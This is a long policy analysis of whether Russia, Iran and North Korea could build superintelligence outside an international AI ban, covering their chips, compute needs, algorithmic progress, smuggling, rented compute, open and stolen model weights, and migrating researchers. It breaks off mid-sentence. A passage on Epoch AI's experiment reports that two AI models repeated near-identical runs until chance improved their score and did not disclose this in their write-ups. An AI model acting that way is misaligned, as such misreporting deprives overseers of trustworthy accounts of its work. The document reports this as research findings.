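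Even with 50,000 chips, North Korea would still be far from having a working cluster. No manufacturer can lawfully sell it the chips, and middlemen tend to deliver small, mixed lots. Chips used for training have to match and share a very fast network, because they constantly exchange results and the slowest one delays the rest. The full 200,000 would also need an uninterrupted supply of about 280 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Some chip or cable is always failing in a cluster of that size, so the operators need engineers who know how to keep a training run going. Nothing in the research that 38 North describes suggests that North Korea has people with this experience at home.

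A modest purchase is a more serious possibility. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the normal price, or half a per cent of what the hackers took from Binance. They would fit into about 125 servers, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services would find a site of that size. At DeepSeek's pace, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks. North Korea would still need a seller and a few capable engineers, but it could easily cover the price. It probably could have done so before the Binance theft too, since $31 million is less than 2% of what the country stole in 2025.

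### Iran's plans and machines

Iran has been more open about its ambitions. In 2021 the then Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, told the country to become one of the world's top ten in AI. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, describes the roadmap that followed. It called for $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained experts by the early 2030s, and projected that AI would make up 12% of the economy.

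Iran's government has budgeted far less for AI than the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, whose AI budgets Recorded Future puts at roughly $1.2 billion and $2 billion. Reported figures for Iran's programme range from $50 million to about $100 million, and in January 2025 a state development fund promised another $15.6 million in grants and $100 million in loans. Recorded Future warns that Iranian conversions into dollars are unreliable. Iran also kept reorganising the programme's leadership. The government opened a National AI Organization in July 2024, and by the following March a semi-official news agency was suggesting that it might be dissolved.

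The best-documented Iranian machine is Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran unveiled in May 2021. It cost about $4.5 million and used some imported hardware of undisclosed origin, according to HPCwire (2021). Tom's Hardware's *Iran Reveals Simorgh Supercomputer, Says Another Is Imminent* gives its peak speed at launch as 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion operations a second, and says it was due to reach one petaflop two months later.

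The finished Simorgh, Iran's flagship supercomputer of 2021, would equal about fifteen H100s if its one petaflop counts 64-bit operations, as supercomputer speeds usually do. A single H100 reaches almost exactly one petaflop at 16-bit precision, but is about fifteen times slower at 64-bit. Simorgh was therefore probably just too small for the ban's declaration rule.

Iran has since bought GPUs, but it hasn't said how many or which kind. When Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, announced the country's first GPU data centre in late 2024, Data Center Dynamics noted that American sanctions made it unclear which chips it could use. CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform* reports that he unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025 and credited a "robust" GPU farm. Yet Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training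 by late September* reports that later that year he said the necessary equipment had been bought, but was still promising to bring all the GPUs online by late September and warned of a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". The farm probably exists in some form, but it could have anywhere from a few dozen GPUs to a few thousand.

Iran's government also wants to make chips. Its Sahand project aims first to produce silicon wafers of 99.9999999% purity, and Recorded Future found a new two-million-square-foot building on satellite images near a silica plant in the same area. A wafer is only the blank disc on which a manufacturer builds chips, so Iran would still need the machines that print circuits onto it. Those machines would be even harder to buy if Iran stayed outside the ban.

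### Iranian models and researchers

Iranian developers have mostly adapted foreign models. Part AI, a company that works with Amirkabir University, has published six open-source models, including Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's BERT. The company and the university also built a public ranking of 25 open models, based on tests with more than 40,000 Persian-language examples.

Adapting a model in this way takes very little compute. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion weights. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training it further on a billion tokens of Persian would take

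6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

This is about 1/2,000 of the ban's limit for further training an existing model, and a single H100 could do it in about two days. Iran could keep making models like these whether or not it joined the ban.

Training a competitive model from scratch is harder. Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told The National (2025) that Iranian models were impressive but small, and that developers ended up with "smuggled chips and second-tier solutions". The government still wants its own large Persian model. Sharif University of Technology helped build the national platform on open-source software so that the platform would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the outside world.

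Iran's strength is its researchers. Its top three universities match or beat Russia's in AI papers and citations, as counted by the university-ranking site EduRank, though they are far behind China's. Citations measure academic influence, and a well-cited department may never have trained a large model. Still, Iran has many more researchers with a visible record than North Korea does, and it would have less trouble staffing a computing cluster if it could get one.

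Iran uses its experts badly, however. Recorded Future thinks the government has pulled scarce experts away from research and into official projects. More than a hundred professors and researchers worked on the national platform, and about seventy professors worked on AI assistants for ministers. Young people have good reason to leave. The Hoover Institution (2025) puts the employment rate among graduates at only 50%. Private companies offer few alternatives. Kiselev describes how sanctions helped Iranian versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s, until members of the elite seized the businesses and many founders gave up.

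### What the war did to Iranian AI

American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February 2026 began a new war with Iran, eight months after the fighting of June 2025. The strikes came just before the planned public release of Iran's national AI platform in March. The fighting died down and then resumed, with no sign of ending in mid-September, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). The war was still on the agenda when Trump, Xi and Putin met in November.

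CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported in August that the two sides had hit at least five data centres since the fighting resumed. Iran repeatedly struck Amazon's in Bahrain, which it accused of serving American military intelligence. One of the five was in Tehran, but it belonged to a bank, so we can infer little about Iran's AI hardware from its loss. It is unclear whether the national GPU farm survived. If it did, it is vulnerable, because a data centre concentrates expensive equipment in a building that is easy to find and hit.

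The damage to Iran's power supply and research staff is even harder to judge. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, but there is no comparable figure for AI researchers, who may have died, fled or stopped work. Some AI researchers work at institutions that Iran's enemies associate with its armed forces, such as Sharif University, which is under sanctions for its links to missile development. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) says the internet blackouts have left large gaps in what outsiders know about Iranian AI in wartime. Outsiders could have missed heavy losses or a small cluster that survived intact.

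The war showed that Iran uses AI for hacking and propaganda, and much of this work relied on American models. State-linked hackers used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to write code and research targets. Investigators found emojis in the debugging messages of one piece of malware, a possible sign that AI wrote the code, since human programmers rarely put them there. A propaganda group whose customers include the government could make a two-minute video of Lego-style characters with AI in about 24 hours. Recorded Future concludes that AI made existing Iranian methods faster without creating new ones.

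Evidence of AI in Iranian weapons is weaker. Commanders often boasted of AI-guided missiles before the war, but the announcements of actual strikes didn't mention them. In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a small Nvidia AI computer in an Iranian-designed drone that Russia had launched. Nobody publicly reported a similar find in a drone that Iran itself launched between 28 February and 1 June 2026. Russia reportedly supplied Iran with drone technology during the war, so Iran may have used such drones without anyone recovering the parts.

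### Sixteen chips

The three countries' known resources differ greatly.

| | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI hardware | Old Nvidia cards, number unknown | A GPU farm of unknown size; Simorgh, at most about 15 H100-equivalents | Reportedly 9,000 GPUs at Sber alone |
| Language models | A translation app | Persian versions of foreign models | GigaChat, with up to 702 billion weights |
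| Researchers | Competent, with few known AI publications | Strong universities, heavy pressure to emigrate | Experienced teams, after heavy losses since 2022 |
| Other main obstacle | Electricity | War | Access to new chips |

Russia is the only one of the three countries likely to have trained a model above the ban's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. On the known evidence, North Korea and Iran could not do so soon with the hardware they have, although Iran could if the Iranian farm had a thousand good GPUs.

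The rule on declaring clusters is much easier to break because its threshold is only sixteen H100s. Microsoft bought that many about every seventeen minutes in 2024. The same capacity would take 48 A100s, which a university computing centre could plausibly have. The centre at Iran's Amirkabir University of Technology already rents out GPUs over the internet and develops language models, according to *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (Amirkabir University of Technology, 2025). If Iran joined the ban, that centre might well have to admit foreign inspectors.

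A cluster of this size can't train a model near the frontier. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about seven months to perform the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. The rule covers such small clusters because several hidden in separate places could add up to a large one, and North Korea could pay for a hundred of them with less than 1% of the Binance money.

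## Could a state with few chips reach superintelligence while the leaders stood still?

With the methods of late 2026, a state with only a few thousand AI chips would have very little chance of building superintelligence. But a halt could last decades, and better methods could gradually make up for a shortage of chips. How much time the coalition would have would depend mostly on how fast methods improved after the leading laboratories stopped work, and estimates of that rate vary enormously.

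### How long would one training run take?

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, which is one reason Scher and colleagues give for setting such low limits. The best available guide is the size of the training runs that have not produced it. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, suggests that the largest runs today are around 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, at least a hundred times the ban's ceiling.

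The time a run takes follows from simple division:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job uses. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 16-bit precision.

| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
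| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate a shorter time, two years for sixteen chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation. Even 40% utilisation may be optimistic for a holdout, since DeepSeek achieved only about 30% by the same measure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, and less for later stages.

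Assuming 10,000 H100s is also generous, since the 9,000 GPUs that Sber reportedly bought may be equivalent to only about 3,000 H100s. A state with 10,000 could exceed the ban's compute ceiling in three days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take most of a year and one of 10^27 would take eight years. Some of its chips would fail before an eight-year run ended. MIRI expects the stock of useful chips outside the coalition to shrink as old chips break down or become obsolete and export controls keep out replacements.

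The leading companies work on a larger scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes training across hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

### The cost of finding out what works

These times cover only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared the cost of final runs with each company's total spending on R&D compute.

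| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

On these figures, a company spends four to ten times as much on research compute as on its final runs. Denain and Wu warn that the shares measure spending rather than operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Spending is the more useful measure for a holdout, because its scarce resource is time on its chips, which idle chips also use up. At these ratios, a 290-day run on 10,000 H100s would become a project of three and a half to eight years.

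A country that is catching up might spend less on experiments, since it can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax's high share fits that theory but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Any saving would end once the holdout reached the point where the leaders had stopped, because it would then have nobody to copy and would have to find out for itself which ideas work.

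### What if methods keep improving?

The case for "no" is strong as long as the computing power required stays fixed, but historically it has fallen. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls by a factor of three each year, an estimate from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

At that rate, a task that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years. The eight-year run on 10,000 H100s would then take less than eleven months. A government that waited two years before starting would therefore finish in just under three years from now, instead of the eight it would need if it started at once with today's methods.

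The same arithmetic eventually applies to very small clusters. Sixteen H100s would now need 5,000 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after eight years the same chips could do the equivalent in about nine months. This is why the draft includes limits on research, which Scher and colleagues concede are "normally a bad idea".

All of this assumes that the threefold rate continues outside the coalition. The historical rate comes from a period when thousands of researchers had growing budgets and many published their findings, and a ban would end most of that.

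### How fast do methods really improve?

Even the historical rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay from February 2026, lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold a year, including the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. His new guess covers all of training, while the 2024 estimate covered only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

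The range is wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and tests of ability become too easy within a few years. Ho's 2024 model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. One critic, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

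For the ban, it matters more whether the gains depend on having more chips. Some methods help large models far more than small ones. The best example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. Forethought cites estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed about sixfold for tiny runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 28-fold for runs of 10^17. The transformer's advantage therefore grew as companies built bigger models, and researchers could mistake this growth for a steady stream of new inventions.

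*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach, attributes close to 90% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to methods of this kind. According to Forethought, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it improved only 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so without another invention of that importance, progress at fixed compute would be much slower still.

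Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than Scher and colleagues thought, and that the case for banning research is therefore weaker. Although the cap would not bind a holdout, a shortage of chips would have a similar effect. The holdout could use the transformer and other published methods straight away, but it would lack the means to discover methods whose benefits appear only in very large runs.

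The evidence for this has an obvious weakness, since Gundlach's team ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, a hundred thousand times larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also doubts that the effect matters much for leading companies. He thinks they probably compare their methods every few months or each year, and compute does not grow enough in that time to distort the result greatly. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a gain that looks roughly threefold shrinks to 2.5-fold when the company tests both sets of methods at the old scale. This is a good argument for a company that already trains at the frontier, but it is less reassuring for a state with a hundredth of the compute, where some of the new methods might hardly help at all.

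As a separate check, Patel and Han trained small models, of up to 10^19 FLOP, using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold in six years, or again 1.9-fold a year. The close match is partly luck, since the two studies measured different things, but both suggest that small models improve more slowly than the headline rates. Patel and Han add that careful selection of data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text along with good.

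How long a holdout would need depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. The table shows the years of progress needed before a final training run could be completed in one year on 10,000 H100s.

| Compute needed with today's methods | 1.9-fold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
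| 10^29 FLOP | 10.4 years | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |

A state with 1,000 H100s would need as long to reach 10^27 FLOP as the table gives for 10^28. Running experiments as well, at the ratios Denain and Wu found, would add two to four years at the slowest rate and one or two at the threefold rate.

### What could a holdout discover by itself?

A holdout would have to produce much of this progress alone. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on an H100 costs between $1.50 and $3. At those prices, running 10,000 H100s all year would cost about $130 million to $260 million, or 3% to 5% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. That is roughly the budget of MiniMax or Z.ai. Both companies are capable, but other companies in their industry make most of the expensive discoveries first.

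Progress could be slow on average and still jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's 2024 estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. (Gundlach's larger figures come from a different comparison.) They worry most about a similar invention that makes much better use of small amounts of further training, or of the compute a model uses while answering, because the coalition might get little warning. An approach other than today's neural networks might also need far fewer chips. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could tighten the limits immediately for thirty days unless the governing council objected, but the new limits would bind only members.

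Developers can also improve a model without a new large pretraining run. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

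In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in open-weight models that reason step by step before answering. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so models with the same perplexity have had equally good pretraining. Ivanov found that, at the same perplexity, the reasoning models' capability still rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held outside the coalition, a state could keep improving its models for years without a large pretraining run. It may not hold, because the developers in the sample could copy one another and learn from stronger closed models.

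Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning helps most on the kinds of task that developers train models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, although progress on other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. A holdout that relied on reinforcement learning might get a model that was excellent at programming but well short of superintelligence.

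### Could existing AI do the research?

A small state might make up for its lack of researchers by using AI to invent better methods. This is the greatest threat to a ban based on compute, because the AI could keep improving methods without more chips. Two pieces of evidence from late 2026 point in different directions.

The first comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November (Pachocki, 2026). Like perplexity, loss is lower when a model predicts better. OpenAI measured it on parts of its own code that the models had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026, it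 has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027.

The acceleration is evidence that progress can speed up, but only weak evidence that AI caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, attributes it instead to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, applying two years of human research all at once and using much more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which makes any later gain look dramatic. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this himself.

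If gw is right, we can infer little about a holdout from the figures. A company can lower loss by using more compute or by finding better methods, and a state with few chips could benefit only from the methods. It would also have to learn those methods, and OpenAI has published its loss figures but not its training recipe.

The second piece of evidence is an Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

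Sol and Fable 5 both failed. After correcting for slower training and for parts that broke the rules, the researchers credited Sol with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and neither reported this properly in its write-up. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human paper. They still didn't fully match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

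For a holdout, the quality of these AI researchers would matter more than the computing power their experiments use. Each model received 3,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 GPUs could supply in eighteen minutes, or nearly 30,000 times a year. A model that succeeded only occasionally might therefore be very useful, provided somebody could tell which of its reported successes were real. At present that takes skilled people, whom a small state would also lack. But Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

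If AI did become good enough at AI research, its discoveries could speed up further discoveries, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Whether this happens depends on how much efficiency improves when the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each generation of AI develops the next one faster, even on the same chips. If it less than doubles, discoveries get harder faster than the AI improves, and progress slows down. Existing estimates fall both above and below a doubling.

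Epoch AI's Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, because so many past gains needed larger training runs. He still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI had automated the research. That gain would cut a training run from 10^27 FLOP to 10^22, which sixteen H100s could finish in less than three weeks. Ho's estimate is for progress in general, not for a small state. A holdout would have far fewer chips to run AI researchers and test their ideas, so any explosion would probably begin later there. But a 15% chance is high when a single success would defeat the purpose of the ban.

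### MIRI's two estimates

MIRI's writings contain two estimates that seem to conflict. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted without global enforcement, the next closest developer would need "a couple of years" to catch up. Another MIRI post, on states outside the agreement, says a "compute-poor rogue state" would need "many years of research" to cancel the coalition's advantage in compute.

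The estimates differ partly because they concern different competitors. The first concerns the next closest developer, which could be a rich company in a country with good access to chips. Without global enforcement, it could keep buying them. The second concerns a rogue state that starts with few chips and whose supply the coalition is blocking.

They also have different endpoints. Scher and colleagues base the "couple of years" on a comparison of models from different countries by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so it covers only the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped, not the further time needed to reach superintelligence.

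A state with few chips could plausibly reach the late-2026 frontier fairly quickly. With 3,000 H100-equivalents, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.7 years using today's methods. If methods became 1.9 times more efficient each year, the state could wait two years and then finish the run in about nine months. Experiments and mistakes would add time, and a run of equal size would not guarantee an equally good model. Even so, Russia might have a model roughly comparable to those of late 2026 around the early 2030s, which is close to what MIRI's shorter estimate implies for a stronger competitor.

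Whether the second distance would take "many years" to cover depends on how far superintelligence is beyond today's models. If it needs 10^29 FLOP with current methods, and methods improve slowly once the leaders stop, a state with 10,000 H100s would need more than a decade. If it needs only 10^27 FLOP and the threefold rate of improvement continues, a one-year run would become possible in less than two years, according to the table. MIRI's reassurance therefore holds only if the gap between the frontier and superintelligence is large, progress outside the coalition is slow, and the state cannot copy or download a model that has already crossed most of that gap.

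This creates some tension in the argument for a ban. The closer people think superintelligence is, the more reason they have to want a halt, but the less progress they should expect a holdout to need. Those who think it is far away can worry less about North Korea, but will also see less urgency.

### Why the date of the halt matters

Both estimates get worse for the coalition if the halt comes later. Until it begins, the whole industry improves methods at the faster historical rate, and the holdout inherits whatever becomes public. Afterwards the holdout has to continue by itself. If methods improve threefold a year before the halt and 1.9-fold a year after it, the cost of delay is

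log 3 ÷ log 1.9 ≈ 1.7.

Each year of waiting would shorten the time the coalition had before a holdout could catch up by about 1.7 years, or by 3.6 years at Ho's tenfold rate. These figures are upper limits because they assume that holdouts obtain all of the industry's progress. The loss would be smaller if companies kept their best methods secret.

OpenAI's loss began to fall faster three months after Scher and colleagues published their draft. They had warned that delay would let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret facilities. MIRI also considers the passage of time one of the greatest difficulties for its plan.

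AI that can do research by itself would help a holdout more than another year of ordinary progress would. If the halt came before such a system existed, a holdout would have to build one with its own people and chips. Limits on training would no longer be enough if the halt came afterwards, because a state with a few thousand chips might need only a copy of the system, which could find methods that made up for the missing hardware.

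## Could they get the chips or models they lack from others?

All three countries can already get a capable AI model for free, because Chinese companies publish theirs. Chips are much harder to get, and without them a state can use a model but can do little to build a better one. A ban would close most routes to new chips if China enforced it, but it would do almost nothing about models that are already public.

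### Smuggled chips

A state that smuggles chips controls them and can use them for anything, including banned training. Restricted chips do reach Russia. Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026) reports that a commercial Nvidia minicomputer, which Russia isn't supposed to be able to buy, guided a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators believe that no human picked the drone's final target. In World Finance's *Russia's other AI war*, the military analyst Samuel Bendett says that "Russia loves NVIDIA microchips", and the article describes Moscow as relying on smuggled or Chinese-sourced parts for its more sophisticated systems.

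This is weak evidence that Russia could smuggle enough chips for a large training run. A drone needs one small computer, and an army can use hundreds of them even if they arrive one at a time, but training needs thousands of matching data-centre chips at one site. The Russia Program adds that data centres built with grey-market equipment are more expensive and less reliable than those in countries not under sanctions.

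Governments could do more to keep chips from Russia even without a ban. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, an October 2026 Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, found that the industry still depended on imported chips and that most of the companies were not under sanctions.

Under MIRI's plan, members would monitor newly made chips and gather existing ones into large clusters under their own control. Smugglers would have fewer chips to buy, and inspectors would be more likely to notice missing ones. Clusters too small to declare would still be a gap. North Korea could pay for chips with the billions it has stolen, but it would have difficulty finding sellers.

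### Rented computing

A state without chips can also pay to use somebody else's over the internet. This is surprisingly cheap. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s need 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 chip-hours. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, the largest training run the ban permits would cost

700,000 × $1.50 to $3 ≈ $1 million to $2 million.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a hundred times as much, but a determined government could still afford it. The ban would therefore depend on providers knowing what their customers are doing.

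Renting a finished model is more limited than renting chips, because the customer gets the model's answers but can't copy its weights or train a successor on the provider's machines. Most documented use of foreign AI by these three states is of this kind. The best example comes from KCSI, a British centre for the study of intelligence, which describes an operation by APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. During the attack, the unit's malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model running on Hugging Face's cloud servers, and the model wrote commands for the malware.

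KCSI takes this as proof that Russia can't build an equivalent model. That conclusion seems too strong, since Sber has trained much larger models. The hackers may have used a public service because it was convenient. The case shows that Russian military intelligence is willing and able to use a Chinese model on someone else's computers.

Rented access is also the easiest kind for a government to cut off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Under a superintelligence ban, inspectors would check how members used their large clusters, partly to stop outsiders from training on them remotely. A holdout that wanted to rent thousands of chips for banned work would have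 to deceive the inspectors or find a provider in another non-member state.

### Open-weight models

APT28 could have run the same model itself, without depending on anyone else. The model's 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits in the memory of one H100.

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. They are some months behind the leading American models, and further behind the stronger ones that American companies have not released. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits American chip controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but says Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. A model some months behind is still far better than anything a holdout could train itself.

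A model's size is only a minor obstacle. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights, about as large as the biggest Chinese models, is a two-terabyte file that would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running it takes at least 25 H100s to hold the weights in memory, or 13 if the developers compress each weight to half a byte. The ban's threshold for declaring a cluster is about the number of chips needed to run one copy.

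A state with a thousand H100s could do much more than that, at least with a smaller model. For each token it writes, a model performs about two operations per active weight. If a model has 36 billion active weights, like GigaChat 3 Ultra, and the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, each chip produces about

(0.1 × 990 × 10^12) ÷ (2 × 36 × 10^9) ≈ 1,400 tokens a second.

A thousand chips could keep about 27,000 copies of the downloaded model working at once, each writing fifty tokens a second. That is far too few to serve a population the size of Russia's, but it would give hackers, weapons designers or AI researchers a very large number of assistants. The same chips would need eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. So a holdout could make heavy use of a downloaded model but would have almost no chance of training the next one from scratch.

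A holdout could still use less computing power to improve an open model, by training it further on specialised tasks, or copy its published design, as Sber did with DeepSeek's. Neither would bring superintelligence much closer with today's models. Even the leading closed models failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, and the open ones are weaker. The danger would be much greater if someone published the weights of a model that could do such research well, because every holdout would get it at once.

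Holdouts would keep any models that were public when the ban began, but members would have no stronger ones to publish because they couldn't train them.

### Stolen weights

The weights of closed models are harder to get, but they are also files that can be stolen. During the Cold War, Soviet intelligence made up for Western export controls by stealing technology, and KCSI argues that theft is easier now that the target is digital. But it gives no example of Russia stealing the weights of an AI model. The case of the North Korean who interviewed for a job at an AI company shows that the country's workers try to get inside such firms, but not that they have stolen weights.

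A model stolen today would be a few months ahead of the best free one, and competitors would soon overtake it. During a halt, a stolen model would stay near the frontier for years. Theft would therefore be more worthwhile after the ban than before it, even though the leading companies would be building nothing new.

The ban would also make the weights easier to guard, since members would run their largest models at a limited number of monitored sites. But a holdout would need only one successful theft, and the coalition might never learn of it. The theft would matter most if the stolen model could do AI research by itself. Otherwise the thieves would have a better model than any they could download, but they would still have too few chips to train its successor, and they couldn't learn from the weights alone how its makers had trained it.

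### Researchers who move

A researcher who moves to a holdout could bring knowledge it lacks, such as their former company's methods for preparing data and its record of failed experiments. These may never have been published, and learning them could save the holdout years, so one well-informed person could be more useful than a shipment of chips.

So far, talent has mostly moved out of Russia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites two companies with Russian roots whose founders preferred to build abroad. Nebius, which grew out of Yandex, signed a multi-billion-dollar contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing, and Plata, a digital bank started by former Tinkoff employees, is expanding in Latin America. *消失的大国* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, says that Russia trains top specialists who then spend their peak years working abroad. It estimates that a top algorithm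 specialist in Moscow may earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while Silicon Valley pays several times as much, plus company shares.

The ban would weaken that pull by forbidding much of the work that draws researchers to California, but some of them might then look for a country that still allowed it. MIRI worries that even a few moving to non-members would give the programmes there "disproportionate capability". Its rule against assisting banned research would apply to members' citizens abroad, so those who moved would still risk arrest. Members would discourage AI researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. They would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, so a holdout would have to offer more money.

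Russia is the only one of the three that could plausibly attract many AI researchers from abroad. It has universities and companies where they could work, and thousands of Russian emigrants already speak the language. But many of those emigrants left because of the war, and a researcher used to working with a hundred thousand chips would find only a few thousand in Moscow. North Korea could pay very high salaries but would struggle to persuade anyone to live there. Iran's best hope would be emigrants willing to return to a country at war. A few committed or well-paid people might still go to any of the three, and the threat of arrest does little to deter someone who never plans to come back.

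### Would China cut them off?

China matters more than any other supplier because it is important to nearly all of these routes. It provides most of the AI chips Russia still imports, as well as the best open models. The Russia Program cites a 2024 survey in which 30% of companies said replacing imported software had in practice meant switching from Western to Chinese products.

Even without a ban, Sber has to wait for Huawei's chips behind Chinese technology companies, which can't buy the most advanced American ones. If China joined the ban, those companies could no longer carry out large training runs, so they would need fewer chips for training, and Huawei might have more to sell. The ban would forbid Huawei to sell them to non-members, but Huawei would be more tempted to do so than it is now. China would have to police the sales strictly, because even a tiny share of Huawei's chips would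 be a large supply for Sber.

Beijing has recently begun to build a system that could help it enforce such rules. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The main AI provisions are these:

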